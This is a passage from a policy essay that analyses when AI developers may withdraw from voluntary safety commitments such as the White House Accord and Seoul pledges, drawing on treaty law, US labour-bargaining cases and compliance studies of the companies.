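The International Court of Justice applied these rules in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997). In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because of environmental objections at home. Czechoslovakia then built its own alternative, which would divert most of the river onto its territory. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was ending the treaty, citing the alternative project as one of its reasons. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October.

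The Court held that Hungary had acted too early. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, so the earlier construction did not entitle Hungary to leave. The judges also considered that Hungary had helped cause the situation by abandoning its own share of the work. For an AI developer, the closest parallel is a rival that is building a huge data centre or training a model that it might later release without safeguards. The rival does not break a promise about release until it releases the model. The parallel is imperfect because releasing a model's weights, unlike diverting a river, cannot be undone. A developer that fears something irreversible therefore has a strong reason to ask for a rule that covers preparations as well as releases, though the others would have to agree to it.

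Both countries eventually broke the treaty. The Court decided that this did not end it either, partly because letting states end a treaty just by all breaking it would set a bad precedent. By the same reasoning, if several of the Accord's signatories missed the December deadline, none of them could conclude from the others' delay that the commitment had ended.

### When circumstances change

A rival can breach only an agreement it has joined. Chinese developers, Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, so they cannot violate it. A signatory that wanted to leave because of their progress would have to argue that circumstances had changed.

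Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty because of changed circumstances only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations that a party still has to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach.

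Hungary also made this argument, citing the end of communism, the project's declining profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The Court rejected all three grounds. It found that the political system of 1977 was not tied closely enough to the purpose of the dams to have been an essential basis of the agreement. The project might have become less profitable, but not enough to transform Hungary's obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty allowed the parties to take account of it. The Court added that this plea should succeed only in exceptional cases because treaty relations need to be stable.

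A plea of changed circumstances does occasionally succeed. In 1998, the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia. The concessions were part of an agreement to promote economic cooperation with Yugoslavia, which had since broken up in a war and largely ceased to exist in its earlier form.

Ordinary competition between AI developers would almost certainly fail the test, and the best evidence is in the companies' own documents. In April 2025, seventeen months before the Accord, OpenAI described a scenario in which a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that a race with weakly protected rivals looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Either company would struggle to claim in 2027 that such a race surprised it. Both had also shown they could write a rule about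 competitors, but the Accord they signed in September does not contain one.

A departing company could argue that, because the frameworks were public, every other signatory knew it would not accept strict limits while rivals ignored them, and that the Accord must be interpreted accordingly. This argument is stronger than claiming surprise, but the frameworks' terms limit it. OpenAI's rule allows it to lower the safeguards for a dangerous capability under certain conditions, but does not mention dismissing an auditor. Under Anthropic's policy, some precautions apply regardless of what anyone else does. The other signatories could not have learned from either document that competition might end the Accord's audits.

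The remaining conditions are also difficult to meet. Competition can make a duty more expensive without changing the duty itself, much as the Danube project became less profitable. Hiring an auditor takes about the same work whether a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival or a month behind. Withholding a model could become far more expensive, and a judge might have more sympathy for a company that had promised to do so. But the possibility of losing sales to a less careful rival is the main reason such promises need a formal commitment. If that rival's arrival were enough to end the promise, it would apply only when nobody was tempted to break it.

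Some changes in circumstances might justify leaving. Suppose Arden, Brook and Calder are withholding their models to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, and somebody releases a model with the same capability for anyone to download free. Holding back would then no longer achieve its main purpose. If the companies had not foreseen this, Calder would have a reasonable case for leaving, and could strengthen it by showing that its own release would add little to the danger. But AI developers do foresee leaks and free imitations, so a careful company would provide for them in the agreement.

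### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic came close to testing what happens when one developer holds back first. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). No incident had prompted the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more.

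Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. He wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, and he did not make the delay depend on any other company.

Suppose that Google releases a powerful new model in December, and Anthropic responds by starting its training early. By the standards above, Anthropic would not have a good excuse. Google would not have broken any promise to Anthropic, because the Accord it signed does not limit when a company may train or release a model, and Demis Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's first essay only in general terms. Anthropic also could not say that circumstances had changed unexpectedly, because Amodei discussed how close the race was in the essay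 in which he announced the delay. Anthropic could still change its mind, since it had announced a decision about its own schedule and had not clearly promised anyone to wait. But it would owe the public an explanation about safety progress, because that is the condition it gave.

A release in December would also be poor evidence that Google had refused to slow down. Developers usually spend months training and testing a model before releasing it, so Google would have made most of the decisions about that release before it could have known about the delay. To tell whether a rival had reciprocated, others would need to know when it started its next pretraining run, which companies rarely disclose. Anthropic's own behaviour also shows that releases can mislead. Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, yet Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release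 of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most powerful ones.

The delay weakens the strongest version of the argument from competition, that no company can hold back alone. Nine months after explaining why it would not promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic did something like a unilateral pause on a small scale. A signatory that claimed it could not wait a few weeks for an auditor would now have to explain why Anthropic could. The delay is consistent with Anthropic's February policy, which concerned what the company would commit to in advance, because a company can choose to do more than it has promised.

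Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that a company can hold back alone without getting the worst payoff, as it does in the games above. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, so investors apparently did not expect anything so bad. However, Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and Scripps News reported that its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. With a price that unstable, a one-day rise could have many causes. Amodei himself described the delays in launching models as costly.

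Anthropic fared worse in an earlier case. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, the race began anyway, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". OpenAI had not agreed to wait, so it did not break an agreement in this case either.

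In both episodes only one company had decided to hold back, so neither shows how companies would behave under a joint commitment to do so. Six weeks is also too short to test a threat that works over many generations of models. A trial would be more informative if two developers announced matching delays, let evaluators confirm that neither had started training, and published the result before either was free to resume.

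## When a withdrawal may be made and when it takes effect

A company with a good reason to leave an agreement may still leave at a bad time. Calder could announce in June that it has left its agreement with Arden and Brook, then release its model that afternoon or hold it back until September. If Calder may leave without any delay, the agreement hardly restrains it, because the promise to hold back dangerous models requires nothing of Calder until it has one, and Calder could leave that same day.

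If companies can never leave a pledge, they may refuse to sign it, or may first weaken its duties until they could accept them permanently. The law on shared commitments usually falls between free exit and no exit. American labour law lets employers leave a bargaining group freely at some times and hardly at all at others, while many treaties let a state leave only after a waiting period.

### Employers who bargain as a group

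In some American industries, competing employers voluntarily negotiate with a union as a group and accept a single contract. One benefit, according to an appeals court quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Charles D. Bonanno Linen Service, Inc. v. NLRB* (1982), is that an employer can make concessions without fearing that its competitors will refuse to make them and gain an advantage. AI developers give nearly the same reason for wanting joint safety commitments.

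In *Retail Associates, Inc* (1958), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining, set out when a member may leave such a group. The dispute involved department stores in Toledo, Ohio. Talks failed in November 1957, and the union picketed one store to put pressure on the rest. That store left the group and signed its own contract. The other stores accepted its departure and asked the NLRB to hold an election to test whether most of their workers still supported the union. Three days after that request, the union sent a telegram saying it no longer wished to bargain with the stores as a group.

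The agency refused to recognise the union's withdrawal because the union was plainly trying to avoid the election. It held that a decision to leave must be sincere and fairly permanent, not just "a measure of momentary expedience". It then stated rules for future cases, although one member thought it improper to announce rules the case did not require. An employer or a union may leave if it gives adequate written notice before the date the contract sets for changing its terms or the agreed date for starting negotiations. Once negotiations have begun, it may leave only with mutual consent or in "unusual circumstances". The NLRB and the courts have accepted extreme financial pressure and the break-up of the bargaining group as unusual circumstances.

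A party that leaves early enough needs no reason. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Sheridan Creations Inc*, one judge quoted the agency's explanation that it lets employers leave a group "for any reason at a proper time" because such groups depend on consent. That judge would have gone further and allowed an employer to leave at any time, unless it acted in bad faith or treated the other participants unfairly.

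In Bonanno, the Supreme Court had to decide whether an impasse in negotiations was an unusual circumstance. Bonanno, a Massachusetts linen company, belonged to a group of ten employers that began negotiating with the Teamsters union in March 1975. By May the talks had reached an impasse because the union wanted drivers to earn commission and the employers insisted on hourly pay. In June the union called a strike against Bonanno alone, and most of the other employers responded by locking out their drivers. Bonanno hired permanent replacements, and in November it wrote that it was leaving the negotiations because of the impasse. The group agreed a contract the following April, and the union demanded that Bonanno honour it.

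Five of the nine justices held that Bonanno was bound. They accepted the NLRB's view that an impasse is normally a temporary deadlock, which ends when someone gives way or economic pressure becomes too great. Negotiators sometimes cause an impasse on purpose, so if it gave everyone a right to leave, a party that disliked the likely result could create one and escape. The NLRB added that employers and unions most need a stable group during an impasse, when they are deciding whether a strike or lockout is worthwhile. The majority conceded that some or all of the justices might have preferred a different rule, but said Congress had left the choice to the agency.

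Chief Justice Burger, in dissent, thought the deadlock was not temporary. When Bonanno left, the talks had been stuck for more than six months, and the strike and lockout had lasted five. He believed Bonanno's departure had helped, since the others soon resumed talks and reached a deal. He also saw little danger that parties would stage deadlocks, because labour law already forbids bargaining in bad faith. Justice O'Connor dissented separately because she opposed both a right to leave at every impasse and a complete ban on leaving. She would have required the NLRB to examine whether this particular impasse was likely to end. The NLRB had conceded that under its rule even a two-year impasse would not be enough, and she objected that "a deadlock cannot be made temporary simply by calling it an impasse."

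Justice Stevens voted with the majority but noted two limits on its decision. An employer may make its participation conditional on a right to leave at impasse, if the union agrees. An employer that never unequivocally agreed to accept the group's result may leave at any time. The rule is therefore a default for parties that have clearly committed themselves and have not agreed otherwise. A departing signatory of the White House Accord would probably rely on the second limit and point to the word "should", although the Accord's closing sentence would weaken that argument.

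### Treaties that do not mention leaving

Helfer observes in *Terminating Treaties* that states include exit clauses in most of their agreements. The AI companies did not include one in their commitments, so the closest treaty rule is Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which covers treaties that don't mention withdrawal. Under Article 56, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state may also leave at any time if all the other parties consent.

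This rule applied when North Korea announced in August 1997 that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and it is still a party. The committee that monitors the covenant reasoned that the drafters had left out an exit clause deliberately, because they included one in a separate protocol on complaints. It also held that the rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them even if their government later decides to leave the treaty.

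By this standard, the answer would differ between the AI pledges. Much of the Accord, such as the regular meetings on standards, resembles an ordinary cooperation arrangement, which parties can usually leave, so its signatories could probably withdraw on a year's notice. The Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks are intolerable is more like the human rights covenant, since it protects people who are not parties. A company would have a weak case for leaving that promise if its only argument were that the text does not forbid withdrawal.

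Under the Vienna Convention, a state that claims the right to leave because of a breach or a change of circumstances must also tell the other parties what it intends to do and why. It must normally wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". If the state learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty were still in force, it may not use those facts to justify leaving later. Suppose a signatory discovers in January that a rival has no auditor, says nothing, and announces in July that this was a serious breach and it is leaving. If the only change since January was that the signatory had finished a profitable model, the others could fairly say that it had accepted the situation.

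A right to withdraw from a treaty normally applies only to the whole treaty. A signatory that wanted to drop its auditor but keep its other commitments would therefore need the other signatories to agree, or a provision in the text that allowed it.

### North Korea's two notices

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and include a statement of those events. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the delay was meant to give the Council a chance to deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace.

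North Korea was the first country to use the clause. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted to take samples at two waste sites because North Korea's account of its nuclear material was inconsistent. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal. It said that a military exercise threatened it and that the inspectors lacked objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). After talks with the United States, it agreed on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, to "suspend the effectuation" of it (International Peace Institute, 2010).

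The notice period had worked as intended, by giving diplomats three months to change the government's mind. But on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing after all, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

Other governments never settled on an answer. In April 2003, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, reports that most observers date the exit to 10 April 2003, three months after the second announcement, although the parties to the treaty never issued a statement confirming it. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States wanted the Security Council to make a statement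 before that date, but China and Russia blocked it.

The second view is more sensible. Notice is supposed to give others time to prepare, and nobody was still preparing in 2002 for a withdrawal that North Korea had called off in 1993. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but doesn't provide for counting the days already elapsed toward a later withdrawal. If that were allowed, an AI developer could give notice every January as a precaution, revoke it just before it took effect, and count those earlier days when it finally wanted to leave. By then its rivals would have stopped paying attention to the notices because they came so often.

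The duty to give reasons was also of limited use. PBS (2003) quotes North Korea's statement that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" and would use its reactors for purposes such as generating electricity. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The inspections also depended on membership. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that the agreement giving the inspectors access lasted only while North Korea was a party. A valid withdrawal would therefore also have ended the main means of finding out what North Korea was doing, although it had already expelled the inspectors a few weeks before its announcement. Embedded evaluators could lose access to a company in the same way if that access rests only on the company's pledge. The notice period might then be outsiders' last chance to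 see which models the company had and how dangerous they were, which is a strong reason for the evaluators to stay until its final day.

### The two American exits from the Paris Agreement

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, lets a country withdraw without giving reasons. The country cannot give notice until three years after the agreement came into force for it, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives the notice, or on a later date specified in the notice.

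President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. His government gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, three years after the agreement came into force. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021, 107 days after leaving. On 20 January 2025 Trump, back in office, ordered a second withdrawal. The UN received the notice a week later, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

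The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took 41 months from announcement to effect, which gave American voters time to choose a government that reversed it. A long notice period would give an AI company's board, investors and staff a similar chance to object. The US delay did much less to keep the country to its commitments in the meantime. Trump said in his 2017 announcement that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that day, and in his 2025 order he declared that the withdrawal would count as effective as soon as the UN was notified. A notice period restrains a party only if the party keeps its commitments until the period ends.

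### Before and after a dangerous capability appears

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the start of negotiations in Retail Associates is when it begins to learn what it must sacrifice to keep the pledge. If Calder leaves in February, when it has no advanced model and no particular reason to expect one soon, it gives up the benefit of the others' restraint without knowing whether it will gain or lose overall. Arden and Brook can reconsider their own plans. A short notice period seems enough, and there is little need to examine Calder's motives.

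Suppose instead that Calder leaves in June, a week after tests show that its new model can do AI research unsupervised for days. The companies made the agreement for exactly this situation, so Calder's withdrawal should not apply to this model. Calder could end its commitment for models it has not begun to train, but its duty to hold this one back has already arisen. Similarly, the English manufacturer in Rose and Frank v Crompton could end its arrangement with the American firm but still had to fill the orders it had accepted.

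It is harder to say when a developer has found a capability. Developers test unfinished models and can often predict a larger model's capabilities from smaller ones, so Calder might suspect in March that its model has a capability the official test confirms in June. If the freedom to leave ended with the official test, Calder would have a reason to postpone the test. Anthropic's old safety policy created a similar incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The start of a training run is a better cutoff because it comes before the results and a company cannot postpone it without delaying its own model.

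Other companies would still need to know when the run had started. The same issue arose in a labour case before the D.C. Circuit (2004). An employers' association and a union had begun negotiating more than eight months before the existing contract expired, without notifying several nursing homes in the group. The homes later tried to withdraw, and the NLRB held that they were too late. Whether or not that decision was right, it is plainly unfair to end the right to withdraw on a date that only some of the parties know.

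The third possibility is that rivals have already acted in reliance on the pledge. Arden and Brook each lost about $300 million in the five months to June, or $60 million a month. Three months' notice would not recover that money. It would cost each of them another $180 million if they had to keep holding back during that time, but it would prevent Calder from taking their customers before they could respond. Once Calder gives notice, the other two should at least be free to leave the same day it does.

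A notice period can also remove the incentive to withdraw in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company could get a single payoff of 5 by racing before its rival responded. If the company must first give notice, and the rival can get ready within the notice period, the company gets 3 until the notice ends and then 1. It would get 3 throughout by staying, so staying is better however little it cares about the future. The company could still cheat in secret and collect the 5, so a notice period is useful only if somebody is checking what the company does.

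Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators has moved from the first of these positions towards the third, because OpenAI offered to match it and Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. If Anthropic ended the evaluators' access now, it would owe OpenAI a warning, which it would not have owed at the start.

### How far models advance during a notice period

Notice periods in treaties suit a world in which little changes in a year. AI developers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long it would take a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in *t* months. If a model could complete ten-hour tasks when a company gave notice, its successors could complete tasks of about 17 hours after a three-month notice period, or 80 hours (two full working weeks) after a year.

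*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* estimates slower growth, with AI capabilities doubling every seven months in software and every five months in cybersecurity. The table shows the growth under each assumption.

| Length of notice | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
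| 12 months | 8-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 36 months (the initial wait in the Paris Agreement) | 512-fold | 147-fold | 35-fold |

The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. But even on the slowest assumption about progress, a year's notice is very long for this industry, and three years would be far too long. A company would be promising to follow precautions designed for models very different from the ones it was then building.

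Competition makes a long notice period even harder to accept. Amodei remarked that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a company with a three-month lead has pledged not to train anything new, and its rivals keep training. After three months' notice, it has lost its lead. After twelve, it is nine months behind, and if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, its rivals' models can complete tasks nearly five times as long as its own can. Few boards would sign such a pledge unless their main rivals had signed as well.

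A three-month wait could also use up most of the period in which a finished model makes money. Policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

These losses arise only when a pledge stops a company from training or releasing models. Keeping an auditor for another year takes some money and staff time but doesn't reduce a company's lead. Twelve months' notice would therefore be reasonable for leaving the Accord's audits, and much shorter notice for leaving an agreement to stop training.

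A fixed notice period is least suitable for a promise to hold back a model until it is safe. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November included a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). If companies adopted that wait as a voluntary pledge, 90 days' notice would be just long enough, because a company that gave notice on the day it finished a model would still have to complete the wait. A promise to wait for adequate safeguards has no fixed length, so a difficult enough safety problem could outlast any notice period. If making a model safe takes eight months and the notice period is three, the company can give notice immediately and release the model five months too early.

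### Whether AI developers should borrow the bargaining rule

The bargaining rule works well because it ties the right to leave to what a party knows. A developer that has seen its test results, like an employer whose talks are going badly, can tell whether the commitment is about to hurt it, and the rule stops it from leaving for that reason. Before it sees them, it can leave without proving anything about its rivals or its finances. The rule also works for continuing duties such as audits. A signatory of the Accord could leave between audits, but if it dismissed its auditor after seeing an unfavourable draft report, it would be doing what the union in Toledo did when it left to avoid an election.

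Labour bargaining has a regular cycle that AI development lacks. Contracts expire on known dates, and a clear interval follows before talks begin again. A large developer may be training one model, testing another and releasing a third in the same week, so it might never find a permitted time to leave under a rule that covered the whole company. This problem is manageable if the rule applies to each model separately, as it would in Calder's case.

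The Bonanno dissents suggest a more difficult objection. Suppose Calder's evaluators go eight months without approving its model or explaining what is missing. By the majority's reasoning, Calder must stay, because deadlocks usually end and a company could otherwise provoke one by refusing to cooperate with its evaluators. O'Connor's approach seems fairer because it considers whether the evaluators or the company caused the delay and whether the delay is likely to end. But an impartial body has to decide those questions. Employers have the NLRB and the courts, while Calder would be judging its own case. Until developers have such a body, a strict rule, though sometimes unjust, is safer than a flexible one that each company applies to itself.

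The requirement of consent is the hardest part to borrow. Under the labour rule, one union and one group of employers have to agree. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Teamsters Union Local*, a union had signed a final contract with an employer that left its group after talks had begun, without the group's consent. An administrative judge admitted that there was no precedent but decided that "mutual consent" meant the consent of both the union and the other employers. The NLRB upheld his decision, so an employer and a union cannot agree to a withdrawal without the rest of the group.

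By analogy, Calder would need consent both from Arden and Brook, who are in the position of the other employers, and from someone who represents the people the agreement protects. Arden and Brook might be glad to end the agreement because they also want to release their models. They might also refuse for the wrong reason, since each profits while Calder's model stays off the market.

Giving competitors such a veto is also legally risky. The Supreme Court confirmed in Brown v. Pro Football (1996), a dispute over American football players' pay, that US employers who bargain jointly have some protection from antitrust law. AI developers have no equivalent protection, and competition authorities would want to examine an agreement that let Brook block Calder's product launch.

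Nobody obviously fills the union's role. A union negotiates for workers who can vote on the result, as the Teamsters' members did when they rejected the first contract with the linen companies. The administration's AI task force could speak for the American public, but it serves a president who promised, on the morning the Accord was signed, not to support guardrails, so it might consent to withdrawals too readily. In Europe, the AI Office would be a more natural choice for companies that signed the Code of Practice, because it already supervises them.

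The embedded evaluators would know the most about the model, but nobody chose them to decide how much risk the public should accept. They are better suited to answering factual questions, such as whether the safeguards Calder promised are in place and working. If they confirmed this, Calder could release the model without anyone's permission, because it would have done what it promised. If they did not, Calder could still leave the agreement for its future models, but it could not release this one.

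## Whether words or conduct show that a company has left

Notice periods help only if companies say they are leaving. A company that no longer wants to keep a safety commitment may instead miss a deadline, reinterpret the text or stop complying without telling anyone. The other signatories then have to decide whether it has left.

Whether a company has left affects what it still owes. If a signatory of the White House Accord left by dismissing its auditor in March, it owes no audit in April. If it is still a party, it remains in breach until it hires another auditor, and the other signatories can keep demanding that it do so.

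### Three rules and four cases

Under an announcement rule, a company has left once it says so. Under a conduct rule, it has left once it stops complying. Under a combined rule, it has left only once it has done both. In the Accord, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and this requirement is a convenient test of all three rules.

A signatory that never hires an auditor and never mentions leaving is still a party under the announcement rule and the combined rule, and it has been in breach since the deadline. Under the conduct rule, it left when it missed the deadline, so its breach ended almost as soon as it began, and it owes nothing in February. By this reasoning, no signatory could be in breach for long, because every serious failure would also be an exit.

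Another signatory announces in March that it is leaving the Accord, but keeps its auditor. It may find the audits useful and object only to the president's role, or its lawyers may dislike joint commitments with competitors. Under the announcement rule it has left, and may dismiss the auditor in June without breaking the Accord. Under the other two rules it is still a party, because its behaviour hasn't changed. That gives it a reason to dismiss a good auditor just to make its exit effective.

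A company might also rewrite its policy and insist that nothing has changed. For example, it might replace the auditor with a panel of its own retired engineers and call them independent. Under both rules that require an announcement, the company is still a party, so the other signatories can compare the panel with what the text requires. By insisting that nothing has changed, the company also helps its critics, because it concedes that the commitment still applies. Under the conduct rule, the further the panel falls short of those requirements, the stronger the company's case that it has left and has no further obligations.

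OpenAI has made claims of this kind about its unilateral commitments. The first version of its Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, described the new version as a set of "targeted improvements", and explained that other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning with its tools, would cover the risk. OpenAI at least made this revision openly and gave reasons for it.

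An earlier case was less clear. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, left in May 2024 and claimed that the company had not kept the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for "safety measures", a broader category that could include work OpenAI would have done anyway. Altman's statement makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had dropped the pledge, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept it, and only OpenAI had the records needed to check.

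In the last case, a company dismisses its auditor without telling anyone. Under the conduct rule, the company has left, so a secret breach counts as a valid exit. Under the other two rules, it is still bound.

| What the company does | Announcement rule | Conduct rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never complies | Party in breach | Left when it missed the deadline | Party in breach |
| Announces exit but keeps complying | Has left | Still a party | Still a party |
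| Rewrites its policy and claims continuity | Party; in breach if the new policy falls short | Has left if the new policy falls short | Party; in breach if the new policy falls short |
| Stops complying and says nothing | Party in breach | Left when it stopped | Party in breach |

The announcement rule and the combined rule differ only in how they treat a company that announces its exit but keeps complying. The conduct rule does badly in the table, but it looks at what a company does, which is what rivals care about when deciding whether to hold back. A company's statements matter to them mainly as evidence of its conduct. If outsiders could observe conduct reliably, the rule would at least be easy to apply.

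### Compliance with the 2023 commitments

The most thorough attempt to observe companies' conduct covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the text of the eight commitments into 30 excerpts and used each as an indicator. The indicators covered, for example, whether a company had outsiders red-team its models or offered rewards to people who report weaknesses. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted only information that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. They searched by hand, with an AI search engine as a supplement.

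The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to do better.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The indicators measured whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on every one of these indicators: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

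A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than a finding that the company left its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and that a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences. They also note that the commitment suits some signatories poorly because those companies largely don't develop models.

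When an assessor relies on public documents, the share of zeros that are mistaken depends on how many complying companies publish proof. Suppose that 80 of 100 companies protect their weights properly but only 30% of those publish proof, and that the other 20 don't protect their weights and publish nothing. The assessor would give 76 companies a zero, although 56 of them comply. If 90% of the complying companies published proof, the assessor would give 28 zeros, and only eight would be mistaken.

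The conduct rule would be hard to apply to the 2023 commitments. Even the best company fell short of a full score, so if lacking evidence on a single indicator counted as leaving, the pledge would have had no signatories by the end of 2024. A lower threshold would avoid this, but the commitments don't specify one, and any cutoff, such as 40%, would be arbitrary. Apple's 13% is poor, but it makes more sense to ask Apple what it has done about the rest than to conclude that it is no longer committed to any part of the pledge.

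Wang and colleagues treat the signatories as still committed and say the commitments survived the withdrawal of President Biden's executive order on AI. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence counts as compliance and require companies to report on it, for example six months after signing. Such a report would also help show whether a company did anything that it would not have done without the pledge, which their scores cannot show.

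### The Seoul deadline and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR's count did not include the other six: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

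Even this simple test had a borderline result for xAI. The company published its framework on time in February, but labelled it a draft, applied it only to future models not yet in development, and promised a revision within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revision in August. A strict reader could say that xAI complied in February, in August or, given how little the draft covered, only in part.

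Apparently none of the six companies without a framework announced that it was withdrawing. They may have lacked frameworks for different reasons. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and may have had no frontier model for a framework to cover, while Mistral was still training large models. Both had left by the end of the summit under the conduct rule, but under the announcement rule they were still signatories, and at least Mistral owed an explanation for not having a framework.

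A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned the promises that continue after the deadline. The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they implement the commitments, except where information is sensitive, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. About three weeks later it published a six-page card, which critics said lacked detail.

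That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had explained the missing card by calling the release experimental, but the signatories argued that a model anyone can use has been released, whatever its label. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It told TIME that one of these testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, had received the model only after its release.

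The critics had the better argument about the "experimental" label, because an experimental model poses the same risk to the public as a finished one. Google had a fair point about the text, which sets no deadline for a model card and does not require government testing. Both sides assumed that Google was still a party. The critics' complaint depended on this, because they could not have held Google to the commitment if the late card counted as a withdrawal.

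### The evaluators promised in September and the access given since

The pledges of 12 September 2026 are a better test of conduct, because they were recent and specific and the evaluators have described their own terms. Amodei had promised evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Altman replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and added, "we will do the same" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). He did not make this conditional on Anthropic's behaviour, so it reads more naturally as a plain promise than as an offer to match Anthropic for as long as it continues.

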